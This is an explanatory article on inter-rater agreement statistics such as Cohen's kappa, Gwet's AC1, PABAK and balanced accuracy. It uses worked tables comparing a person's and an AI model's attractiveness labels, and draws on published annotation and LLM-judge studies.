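# Measuring agreement between human and AI judgements of attractiveness: percent agreement, chance and kappa

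## Percent agreement, chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which judges who work separately give the same items the same labels. The judges might be two doctors reading the same scans, or two coders sorting the same newspaper articles. Statisticians have proposed many measures of agreement since the 1950s, and AI researchers now use them to compare models with people. Attractiveness is a hard case because a face has no correct label, so researchers can only compare one judge's labels with another's.

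Suppose a person and a model each label the same 100 photographs of faces as either "attractive" or "unattractive". The results fit into a table with four cells.

| | Model: attractive | Model: unattractive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: attractive** | a = 31 | b = 19 | 50 |
| **Person: unattractive** | c = 19 | d = 31 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Cells a and d hold the matches, with 31 faces that both judges label attractive in cell a and 31 that both label unattractive in cell d. Cell b holds the 19 faces that only the person labels attractive, and cell c the 19 that only the model does. The totals at the edges give each judge's base rate, the share of faces that judge labels attractive. Both are 50 percent here.

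Percent agreement is the share of items in the two matching cells, (a + d) / n, where n is the number of faces. In this table it is 62 percent. Some papers call it raw agreement or exact match. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, includes in the denominator only the items on which both sides produced a valid label. Under that rule, any faces a model declines to judge are left out of the comparison.

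Percent agreement is also called accuracy. *Pothen* (2026), which tests whether models can tell where cultural objects come from, notes that an automated judge's agreement with human labels is the same number as its accuracy against them. But calling it accuracy assumes that the human label is correct, which is an odd assumption when the label is one person's opinion of a face.

### One person or several

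The table describes a one-to-one evaluation, which compares one person's label with one model's label for each face, without averaging across people. Many studies instead compare the model with a consensus label, which is the majority vote or average of several people's labels. The two designs can give quite different figures for the same model.

Suppose, for example, that every face has a majority opinion in the population, and that each person gives the majority label with probability 0.8, independently of everyone else. A model that always outputs the majority label will match a single person on 80 percent of faces. It will match the majority vote of three people on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90 percent, of faces. Agreement rises even though the model is the same, because the vote cancels some of the individual differences that make single people hard to match.

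A related effect appears when researchers keep only the items on which people agree. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), an economics paper in which people and language models classified the same articles, the main comparison used articles where at least two human raters agreed. The paper notes that this selects easier cases and mechanically inflates accuracy. It therefore also compared each rater with each model, and agreement ranged from 62.5 to 75 percent. Averaging matters for faces too. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), most of the models tracked the average human rating far more closely than individual people tracked one another.

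The agreement between a model and a person means little without a human-human baseline, the agreement between two people on the same items by the same measure. A model that matches a person on 70 percent of faces is doing badly if two people match on 90 percent, but about as well as another person would if two people match on only 70 percent.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) shows one careful way to measure the human baseline. Three people rated each turn of a dialogue. The researchers compared the models with one of the three, picked at random, and measured human agreement using only the other two, so that no rating was used in both measurements. The models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, or more often. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran a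 larger comparison, with 13 language models and three human coders labelling 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another, and the models agreed less with the coders where the coders agreed less among themselves.

A model can beat the baseline just by being more typical than the average person, without being a more discerning judge of faces. In the arithmetic above, two people match each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of faces, while the model matches each of them on 80 percent.

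### How chance produces matches

All these percentages include matches that would occur even if the two judges had nothing in common. Suppose the person labels 80 of the 100 faces attractive and the model labels every image attractive. The cells are then a = 80, b = 0, c = 20 and d = 0. Percent agreement is 80 percent, even though the model is a constant labeller and does not distinguish between faces.

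A model need not be so crude to profit from a lopsided base rate. Let it draw 80 faces out of a hat and label those attractive. On average, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the faces will get "attractive" from both judges and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent will get "unattractive" from both, which makes 68 percent agreement from a lottery. In general, if h is the person's base rate and m the model's, the chance agreement is

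chance agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m).

The statistician Martin Bland uses the same numbers in a textbook example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*. He compares an observer who answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects with three colleagues. The first answers "yes" equally often and matches the observer on 80 subjects. The second always answers "no" and also matches on 80. The third's answers are unrelated to the observer's but still match on 68. Percent agreement therefore cannot distinguish the first colleague, who shares some of the observer's judgement, from the second, who answers "no" regardless of the subject.

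The lecture notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* describe a 1990 review in which a panel of doctors judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of doctors agreed on between 60 and 82.5 percent of cases. If the doctors called half the operations appropriate, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and every pair did better than that. If they called 80 percent appropriate, chance agreement would be 68 percent, and some pairs did worse. The percentages were published without the base rates, so readers could not tell whether every pair had agreed more often than chance.

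### Cohen's kappa, step by step

In *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction called kappa, which he defined as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration" (quoted in Popping, 1983, *Computer Programs on Nominal Scale Agreement*). Some earlier coefficients had assumed that both judges use each label at the same rate as each other. Cohen objected that a difference in these rates is itself a source of disagreement, so he computed chance agreement from each judge's own base rate.

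To get kappa from the table, first turn the four cells into proportions by dividing each by n. Then:

1. Add the matching cells to get the observed agreement, pₒ = a + d.
2. Multiply the base rates to get the chance agreement, pₑ = (a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d).
3. Subtract to get the agreement beyond chance, pₒ − pₑ.
4. Divide by 1 − pₑ, the most that agreement could exceed chance if every label matched.

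The result is

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the judges agree on every item, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative, but never below −1, when they agree less often than that.

The subtraction in step 3 simplifies nicely. Since a + b + c + d = 1, the surplus in the first cell is a − (a + b)(a + c) = ad − bc. The surplus in the last cell, d − (c + d)(b + d), comes to ad − bc as well. The denominator, 1 − pₑ, is the disagreement that chance predicts, so it equals (a + b)(b + d) + (c + d)(a + c). Putting these together gives the formula that *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of kappa-like statistics for two-by-two tables, uses:

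kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (c + d)(a + c)].

So agreement exceeds chance exactly when ad, the product of the matching cells, is larger than bc, the product of the mismatching cells.

The same 62 percent agreement can give different values of kappa. In the table above, both judges label half the faces attractive, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.24. If both judges instead label 80 of the 100 faces attractive and still agree on 62, the cells must be a = 61, b = 19, c = 19 and d = 1. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.62 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about −0.19.

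| | Both base rates 50% | Both base rates 80% | Person 80%, model 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells a, b, c, d | 31, 19, 19, 31 | 61, 19, 19, 1 | 80, 0, 20, 0 |
| Percent agreement | 62% | 62% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0 |

Counting disagreements makes the negative value easier to understand. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) gives Cohen's other description of kappa, as the fraction of the disagreement expected by chance that does not occur. When the base rates are 50 percent, 50 disagreements are expected by chance. The judges have 38, which is 12 fewer, so kappa is 12/50, or 0.24. When the base rates are 80 percent, only 32 disagreements are expected by chance, so the same 38 are six more than expected and kappa is negative.

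The value −0.19 is close to the worst possible score at those base rates, though it may look only slightly low. Two judges who each label 80 of 100 faces attractive must both choose at least 60 of the same faces, so percent agreement cannot fall below 60 and kappa cannot fall below −0.25. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling* criticises kappa for not fully controlling for this forced agreement.

The constant labeller's kappa is exactly zero whatever the person's base rate. With m = 1, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal h, so their difference is zero. The only exception is when the person also gives every face the same label as the model. Chance agreement is then 1, the formula divides zero by zero, and kappa is undefined. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two models labelled research papers, could not report kappa for one set of papers because every paper in it belonged to the same category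 by design.

### The even-split shortcut

If one judge labels exactly half the items attractive, kappa needs no table. Put h = 1/2 into the formula for chance agreement:

pₑ = m/2 + (1 − m)/2 = 1/2.

The model's base rate cancels out. Whatever the other judge does, chance agreement is one half, and so

kappa = (pₒ − 1/2) / (1/2) = 2pₒ − 1.

Let the person label 50 faces attractive and the model 80, with 62 matches. The cells are a = 46, b = 4, c = 34 and d = 16, and kappa is 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, just as when both judges split evenly. It follows that against an evenly split set of human labels, kappa and percent agreement must rank any group of models in the same order, because one is a straight-line rescaling of the other. (For any two-label task, the expression 2pₒ − 1 is also an older coefficient, Bennett's S, whose critics complain, according to *Interrater agreement statistics under the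 two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024), that a mere rescaling corrects for nothing.)

The shortcut is still a good approximation when the split is only roughly even. If the two base rates are 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, chance agreement is 1/2 + 2xy, which stays near one half as long as either x or y is small. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) provides a real example. The study's author and an automated judge each labelled 200 chatbot responses by whether the chatbot disclosed being an AI. Both said yes for 111 responses and both said no for 80; the judge alone said yes for 7, and the author alone for 2. Percent agreement is 95.5 percent. The base rates are 59 percent for the judge and 56.5 percent for the author, so the shortcut is slightly off, giving 0.91 against a published kappa of 0.908. The error is larger with base rates of 55 and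 80 percent: at 62 percent agreement, the shortcut gives 0.24, while the true kappa is 0.19.

In the example with base rates of 50 and 80 percent, the model labels 30 more faces attractive than the person does, a difference in base rates known as rater shift. The two can therefore agree on at most 70 faces, which caps kappa at 0.4. Cohen suggested dividing kappa by this maximum, a step that, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, researchers seem largely to have forgotten. Here the division gives 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. The original kappa is the better description if the question is about the labels themselves, and the adjusted value is better if the question is about how the judges sort faces once each has settled how many to call attractive.

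### What kappa leaves open

Cohen's chance agreement, as *Interrater agreement statistics* describes it, is calculated from each judge's observed label rates on the assumption that the judges' labels are independent, meaning that knowing one judge's label for a face tells you nothing about the other's. The word "chance" does not imply guessing, because two judges can satisfy this assumption while following strict rules. For example, a person might label symmetrical faces attractive while a model responds only to the brightness of the photograph. If symmetrical faces are equally common in bright and dim photographs, kappa will be zero.

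Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two hypothetical judges who have the same base rates as the real ones but whose labels are unrelated. It is not a count of the lucky matches in a particular table. If two judges with base rates of 80 percent match on all 100 faces, chance agreement is 68 percent, but it would be wrong to conclude that 68 of their matches were accidents.

Kappa also does not show which judge is right, since swapping the person's labels with the model's leaves it unchanged. *AI Identity Disclosure* therefore treats the nine mismatches in its table as disagreements rather than errors by the automated judge. Nakamura and colleagues list three possible reasons for a mismatch between a model and a person: the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the item and the instructions allow more than one defensible answer. For attractiveness, the third will often be the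 natural explanation, and when the judgement is purely a matter of taste, it may be the only one.

Agreement doesn't show why the judges agreed. If a person and a model both labelled every smiling face attractive and every other face unattractive, kappa would be a perfect 1, even though they had measured smiling. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, makes the general point that agreement shows consistency but cannot establish that the judges measured what they were supposed to measure. Oversimplified or biased instructions can produce high agreement.

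That leaves the question of how large a kappa should be. Most papers answer with a set of verbal bands from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Verbal label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Poor | any negative value |

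The bands are conventions. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. For the 149 patients from Winnipeg, the neurologists' kappa works out at 0.208, which falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair". Other authors have since redrawn the scale. Bland prefers a version by the statistician Douglas Altman whose top band is "very good", because he finds "almost perfect" too good to be true. *Whose Safety?* still used the 1977 bands in November 2026, calling them "the usual scale".

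Agreement of 62 percent on the faces falls in the "fair" band when both judges label half of them attractive, but in the "poor" band when both label 80 percent attractive. With only 100 faces, even the "fair" rating is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval around a kappa of 0.24 runs from about 0.05 to 0.43, which is from "slight" to "moderate".

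## When almost every label is the same: 90 percent agreement and a kappa below zero

Two judges can agree on nine items in ten and still have a kappa in the lowest band of the Landis and Koch scale. In *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a test for medical chatbots from 2,000 questions that people in Bangladesh had posted on Facebook. Ten general practitioners wrote the answers. Two doctors who had not written the answer then rated it as adequate or inadequate, without knowing who wrote it. The two ratings matched for 90.4 percent of the answers, but Cohen's kappa was −0.011.

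| | Second rating: adequate | Second rating: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rating: adequate** | 1,804 | 96 | 1,900 |
| **First rating: inadequate** | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

Both base rates are 95 percent, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. This is just above the observed agreement of 0.904, so kappa is negative, at (0.904 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.011.

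Kappa is below zero because the two columns of ratings share slightly fewer rejections than expected by chance. Each column contains 100 rejections. If the two sets were unrelated, about 5 answers would appear in both, but only 4 did. With one more shared rejection and the same totals, kappa would have been exactly zero.

Ahmed and colleagues also computed two other chance-corrected coefficients from this table, PABAK (0.808) and Gwet's AC1 (0.894). On the Landis and Koch scale, an AC1 of 0.894 would be "almost perfect", while the kappa of −0.011 is "poor".

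Suppose a person and a model label the same 2,000 faces, and each calls 1,900 of them attractive. Their labels match on 90.4 percent of the faces, but the 100 faces the model calls unattractive overlap with the person's 100 no more than a random draw would. A labeller that called every face attractive would agree with the person more often, on 95 percent of the faces.

### What each coefficient counts as chance

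The rival coefficients all have kappa's form, (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), and use the same observed agreement, pₒ. They differ in the chance term, pₑ. As before, h is the person's base rate and m is the model's. Their average is p.

Scott's pi, from 1955, uses the average of the two judges' base rates, p, for both judges, so pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes Cohen's formula as assuming that the judges' base rates differ and Scott's as assuming that they are the same. Pi and kappa are equal when the base rates are equal, as they are for the doctors. When they differ, Scott's chance term is larger by (h − m)² / 2, so pi is lower than kappa. If a person calls 80 percent of faces attractive and a constant labeller calls all of them attractive, kappa is 0 but pi is −0.11.

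Pi makes most sense when the judges are interchangeable. The doctors were more or less interchangeable, since nobody rated their own answers and the "first" and "second" raters therefore cannot have been the same two people throughout. A person and a model are not interchangeable, which is a reason to keep their base rates separate.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed share of disagreements and Dₑ is the share expected by chance. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from both judges' pooled labels will differ. For n items, this is 2p(1 − p) × 2n / (2n − 1). The last factor is almost 1 in a large sample, so with two judges, two labels and no missing data, alpha is nearly the same as pi. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that the same near-equality holds when judges can give an item several labels. Alpha is useful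 because it also accepts any number of judges, missing ratings and scales on which some mismatches are worse than others.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in 1993. It sets pₑ to 1/2 regardless of how often the judges use each label, so it equals 2pₒ − 1. This is the two-label form of Bennett's S, which Gwet (2008) lists as the G-index of Holley and Guilford. For the doctors, PABAK is 2 × 0.904 − 1 = 0.808.

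AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the least obvious chance term: pₑ = 2p(1 − p). Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, trace where it comes from:

1. Assume that each judge is certain about some items and flips a fair coin for the others.
2. Count a match as chance agreement if at least one of the judges flipped a coin for that item.
3. A coin flip produces a match half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items that involved a flip.
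4. Nobody can observe that share, so estimate it from the labels as 4p(1 − p), on the reasoning that an even split may be a sign of coin-flipping.

With an even split, the estimated share of items involving a flip is 100 percent. At the doctors' base rate, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 19 percent. Half of that, 0.095, is the estimated chance agreement, so AC1 is (0.904 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.894.

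| Coefficient | Chance term | Its value for the doctors | Coefficient for the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | hm + (1 − h)(1 − m) | 0.905 | −0.011 |
| Scott's pi | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.905 | −0.011 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as Scott's pi, drawn without replacement | 0.905 | −0.010 |
| PABAK | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.808 |
| AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.095 | 0.894 |

### The two kappa paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two kinds of result they considered paradoxical. In the first, as with the doctors, agreement is high but kappa is low because nearly all the labels are the same.

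This happens often in AI research, where annotators check a system's output and find most of it correct. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track the harms of AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 on tasks where one annotator gave every item the same label. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was again 0.00. With one mismatch, kappa can be zero only if one rater gave every model the same score. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed on all 14 models, but in that case the formula gives 1, or no value if every score was identical. Both papers attribute the zeros to the paradox and rely on AC1 instead. But an annotator who gives every item the same label provides no evidence that they can tell good output from bad.

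The second paradox concerns judges who call different proportions of faces attractive. Suppose a person calls 60 of 100 faces attractive, a lenient model calls 70 attractive, and a strict model calls 30 attractive. Each model gives the same label as the person for 60 of the 100 faces.

| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Cells a, b, c, d | 45, 15, 25, 15 | 25, 35, 5, 35 |
| Model's base rate | 70% | 30% |
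| Percent agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Chance agreement | 54% | 46% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The strict model's base rate is 30 points away from the person's and the lenient model's only 10, yet the strict model has the higher kappa. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains that judges with similar base rates usually have more agreement expected by chance, so the same percent agreement gives them a lower kappa. Here the person and the lenient model both call more than half the faces attractive, so their chance agreement is above 50 percent, while the strict model calls fewer than half attractive, which puts its chance agreement with the person below 50 percent.

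The strict model's higher kappa makes more sense when we look at the faces each model labels attractive. The person likes 45 of the lenient model's 70, or 64 percent, which is barely more than the 60 percent they would like, on average, in a random batch. They like 25 of the strict model's 30, or 83 percent. The strict model misses many faces the person likes, but its labels are a better guide to the person's taste.

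Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's 1993 paper put both paradoxes into one formula. It uses two numbers from the table, with n again the number of faces:

- the prevalence index, PI = (a − d) / n, which is far from zero when one label dominates
- the bias index, BI = (b − c) / n, which is the difference between the two base rates

Chance agreement then equals (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2, and substituting this into the definition of kappa gives

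kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

For any fixed agreement below 100 percent, a larger prevalence index (PI) lowers kappa, which is the first paradox, and a larger bias index (BI) raises it, which is the second. The doctors have a PI of 0.9 and a BI of 0, so their kappa is (0.808 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = −0.011. The lenient model has a PI of 0.3 and a BI of −0.1, and the strict model has these two values swapped.

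The formula also shows that PABAK is the kappa that the same percent agreement would give in a table with PI and BI both at zero. For the doctors, such a table would require a set of answers of which they rejected half. They rated no such set, and their table gives no evidence that they would agree on 90 percent of it.

### Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy

Some researchers sidestep the argument about chance by measuring association. The Matthews correlation codes each label as 1 or 0 and computes the ordinary correlation between the two judges:

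Matthews correlation = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The numerator of the Matthews correlation is ad − bc, which also decides the sign of kappa. Kappa divides ad − bc by the ordinary average of (a + b)(b + d) and (c + d)(a + c), while the Matthews correlation divides it by their geometric average, which is never larger. The two measures are therefore equal when the base rates are equal, as for the doctors, and otherwise the Matthews correlation is further from zero. It is 0.13 for the lenient model and 0.31 for the strict model. A constant labeller has no Matthews correlation, because the formula would divide by zero.

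Balanced accuracy treats one judge's labels as the truth. If that judge is the person, it is the average of two shares: the share of the faces the person calls attractive that the model also calls attractive, and the share of the faces the person calls unattractive that the model also calls unattractive.

balanced accuracy = ½ [a / (a + b) + d / (c + d)]

In the face version of the doctors' table, the shares are 95 percent and 4 percent, and balanced accuracy is 0.49. A labeller that gives every face the same label always gets 0.5, because it is right about all of one group and none of the other. Many papers report the equivalent Youden's J, which is the sum of the two shares minus 1, so the same labeller gets 0.

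Balanced accuracy does not depend on the mix of faces, as long as the model does equally well within each group whatever the mix. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for this reason. They study language models that act as judges, flagging other models' responses when they break a rule, so that researchers can compare how often different models offend. Suppose a model breaks the rule at a true rate x. The judge will report a rate of

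(share of violations caught) × x + (share of acceptable responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − x).

The difference between two models' reported rates equals the difference between their true rates times the judge's J. If J is 0.5, the reported difference is half the true difference.

In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break the rule. An eager judge catches 76 percent of them and wrongly flags 15 percent of the other 917, while a cautious judge catches 57 percent and wrongly flags 8 percent. The eager judge has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but the cautious judge has the higher ordinary accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and the higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from the published counts).

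Collot and colleagues say the judge with the higher balanced accuracy is the correct choice, but J leaves out sampling noise. The eager judge flags more responses in total, so its reported rates vary more from sample to sample. Differences between models appear about 25 percent larger with the eager judge than with the cautious one, but the noise is also about 24 percent larger, so the two are about equally good at detecting a small difference. The Matthews correlation takes this noise into account and is nearly the same for both, at 0.43 and 0.42. In the second example, balanced accuracy is slightly higher for a judge that raises some false alarms than for one that raises none, even though the judge that raises none would need about a quarter fewer responses to detect the same small difference.

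The paper's simulation is better evidence. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked the models 75.2 percent of the time, against 67.5 percent for ordinary accuracy. The comparison did not include kappa or the Matthews correlation.

Collot and colleagues also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, because the aim is then accuracy, not consistency between two labellers. Whether a human label counts as the truth depends on the question. If an app has to predict which faces one user will like, that user's labels are the truth by definition, and balanced accuracy is a sensible measure. The same holds for a model that predicts a group's majority opinion, provided enough people have voted to establish it. But one person's label is not the truth about whether a face is attractive in general, and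 a model that disagrees with that person may agree with most other people. Swapping the roles of person and model also changes balanced accuracy, but not kappa or the Matthews correlation.

### Does AC1 repair kappa?

Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement. Kappa's chance term uses every label in the table, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the objection as being that this treats every label as if a judge had assigned it at random. Doctors who approve 95 percent of answers are presumably reading them, not labelling at random. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, adds that chance agreement should never exceed 50 percent, whereas kappa's chance term can reach 100 percent. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) points out that AC1's formula enforces the 50 percent limit for any number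 of labels.

AC1 is appealing in practice because it stays close to percent agreement. In the 2013 comparison, four pairs of clinicians diagnosed schizoid personality disorder and agreed on 88 to 100 percent of patients. Their kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1 and their AC1 values from 0.757 to 1. James also describes AC1 as more stable than kappa when one label is much more common than the other.

Kappa depends on the sample, as its critics rightly say. Suppose a model matches a person's judgement on 90 percent of the faces the person finds attractive and 90 percent of those the person finds unattractive. If the person finds half the faces attractive, kappa is 0.80. If the person finds 95 percent of them attractive, kappa drops to 0.43, although the model is just as good at telling the two groups apart. Anyone who compares kappas from datasets with different base rates can mistake a difference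 in the faces for a difference between the models.

AC1 does not solve this problem. The next table compares the discerning model with the random-looking one from the doctors' table. The person calls 1,900 of the 2,000 faces attractive in both cases.

| | Labels unrelated to the person's | Matches the person on 90% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Cells a, b, c, d | 1,804, 96, 96, 4 | 1,710, 190, 10, 90 |
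| Percent agreement | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| PABAK | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Kappa | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| Matthews correlation | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The discerning model identifies 90 of the 100 faces the person dislikes, and the other model identifies 4. AC1 and PABAK both give the worse model a slightly higher score. Kappa understates the discerning model's performance, but it ranks the two models correctly.

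Vach and Gerke explain why AC1 behaves this way. The quantity 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is also the probability that two unrelated judges with base rate p will disagree. As labels become more lopsided, unrelated judges agree more often, so kappa's chance-agreement term rises while AC1's falls. If agreement stays at 90 percent while both base rates rise from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.69 to −0.05, and AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.85 to 0.89.

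At base rates of 95 percent, the lowest possible agreement is 90 percent, so AC1 cannot fall below 0.89. Two judges labelling at random at those rates would average an AC1 of about 0.90. Vach and Gerke give a similar example with base rates of 90 percent, where the lowest possible agreement is 80 percent. At that level of agreement, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

Ahmed and colleagues' paper contains a real case of this. They had a language model rewrite questions into standard Bangla or English, and two annotators checked whether 500 of the rewrites were faithful. Each annotator rejected 5 rewrites, but never the same one. Agreement was 98 percent, the lowest possible with those rejection rates, and AC1 was 0.980.

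Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did. This stability is a weaker argument for AC1 when base rates are 95 percent, because AC1 can then only range from 0.89 to 1. Gwet also argued in 2008 that AC1 is the less biased estimator. Vach and Gerke reply that his "true" value comes from the same coin-flipping model as AC1, so we should expect AC1 to be closer to it.

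Vach defended kappa's dependence on the base rate in a 2005 paper. On this view, a low kappa in a lopsided sample correctly indicates that the sample contains little evidence that the raters can tell the categories apart. Kraemer and colleagues made much the same point in 2002, writing that high reliability is very difficult to achieve "in a very homogeneous population". An album of fashion models, for instance, would be a poor test of whether two people share a taste in faces, because they would find so few faces to reject.

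This reading seems right for the question of whether a model tracks a person's opinions, since tracking means telling apart the faces that the person tells apart. AC1 is closer to a measure of how often two sets of labels will be the same. That can matter too, for example to a company deciding whether it can replace one annotator with another on a stream of similar material, but percent agreement measures it directly, without a model of coin-flipping. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own scale for interpretation. They object to using the Landis and Koch bands for it, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against this.

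A kappa near zero might mean that the doctors couldn't recognise a bad answer. It could also mean that all 2,000 answers were good, since doctors wrote them, and that the rejections were occasional slips that had no reason to coincide. The table fits both explanations. Ahmed and colleagues call kappa "uninformative" here, but they also say that they do not claim high chance-corrected agreement. They kept only the 1,804 answers that both doctors accepted, and describe this rule as conservative regardless of the coefficients. The rule is strict, but because the two doctors' rejections were unrelated, the ratings don't show that the 196 discarded answers were worse than the ones they kept.

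Kappa is also imprecise when one label is rare. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that very unequal labels typically give it a large standard error. In the check of 500 rewrites, kappa was −0.010. If the annotators had shared a single rejection, with the same totals, it would have been 0.19. The published 95 percent confidence interval, from −0.016 to −0.004, does not reflect how much one shared rejection would change kappa. The doctors' interval of −0.050 to 0.029 is more trustworthy because it is based on 2,000 answers, with 100 rejections on each side.

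### An experiment with known answers

Most of this dispute rests on algebra and invented tables. Zhao, Feng and colleagues tried to settle it with real judgements in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (2022). More than 300 people looked at bars on a screen and picked the longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew every right answer.

They matched the judgements into 9,950 pairs and resampled these to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions differed in the number of possible labels (2, 4, 6 or 8), in difficulty, which was set by how many pixels separated the two longest bars, and in how unevenly the right answers were spread among the labels.

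The design let Zhao and colleagues estimate how many matches were lucky. People who guessed were almost always choosing between the two longest bars, so two guessers should match on the right bar about as often as on the wrong one. Doubling the number of wrong matches gives the number of lucky matches. The researchers subtracted the lucky matches from all matches and called the remainder the true reliability.

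| Measure | Variation in true reliability explained | Average, all sessions | Average, two-label sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Bennett's S (PABAK with two labels) | 69% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Percent agreement, the measure that the others were meant to improve on, was the best predictor of true reliability. Kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha all did badly, and much of the error came from uneven answers. Kappa averaged 0.37 when the right answers were evenly split, but 0.04 when 99 percent of the items had the same right answer, although true reliability had hardly changed. Agreement by luck depended mainly on difficulty, rising from 2 percent in the easiest sessions to 38 percent in the hardest, and no coefficient's estimate of chance agreement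 tracked that rise.

This is good evidence that kappa's chance term is a poor estimate of how many agreements are lucky guesses, but weaker evidence against using kappa to measure how well raters can tell two kinds of item apart. If 99 of 100 items have the same right answer, the ratings contain almost no information about that ability, and Vach's argument predicts a kappa near zero.

The definition of true reliability also favours percent agreement. True reliability is percent agreement minus the lucky matches, which averaged only 13 percent. The corrected coefficients also divide by 1 − pₑ, a step that is not part of the definition. Even a coefficient with exactly the right chance term would therefore have averaged about 0.555 / 0.87 = 0.64, above the true 0.555.

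Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a single visual task with two raters per session may not represent other kinds of judgement, and they ask for replications. Judging attractiveness is especially different from their task, because the experiment identifies chance agreement by counting how often two people agree on a wrong answer, and ratings of attractiveness have no wrong answers.

### Reporting a lopsided table

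*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* proposes reporting agreement separately for each label instead of choosing between coefficients. Agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c) for "attractive" and 2d / (2d + b + c) for "unattractive". In the face version of the doctors' table, these are 95 percent and 4 percent, so agreement on "unattractive" is slightly below the 5 percent that chance would give.

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and they warn against picking whichever one looks most favourable afterwards. They also recommend reporting percent agreement, the base rates and at least one alternative coefficient. Matches on the common label, they point out, are sometimes valuable. An aircraft engineer who leaves most boxes on a defect checklist unticked has done useful work, provided they looked for each defect.

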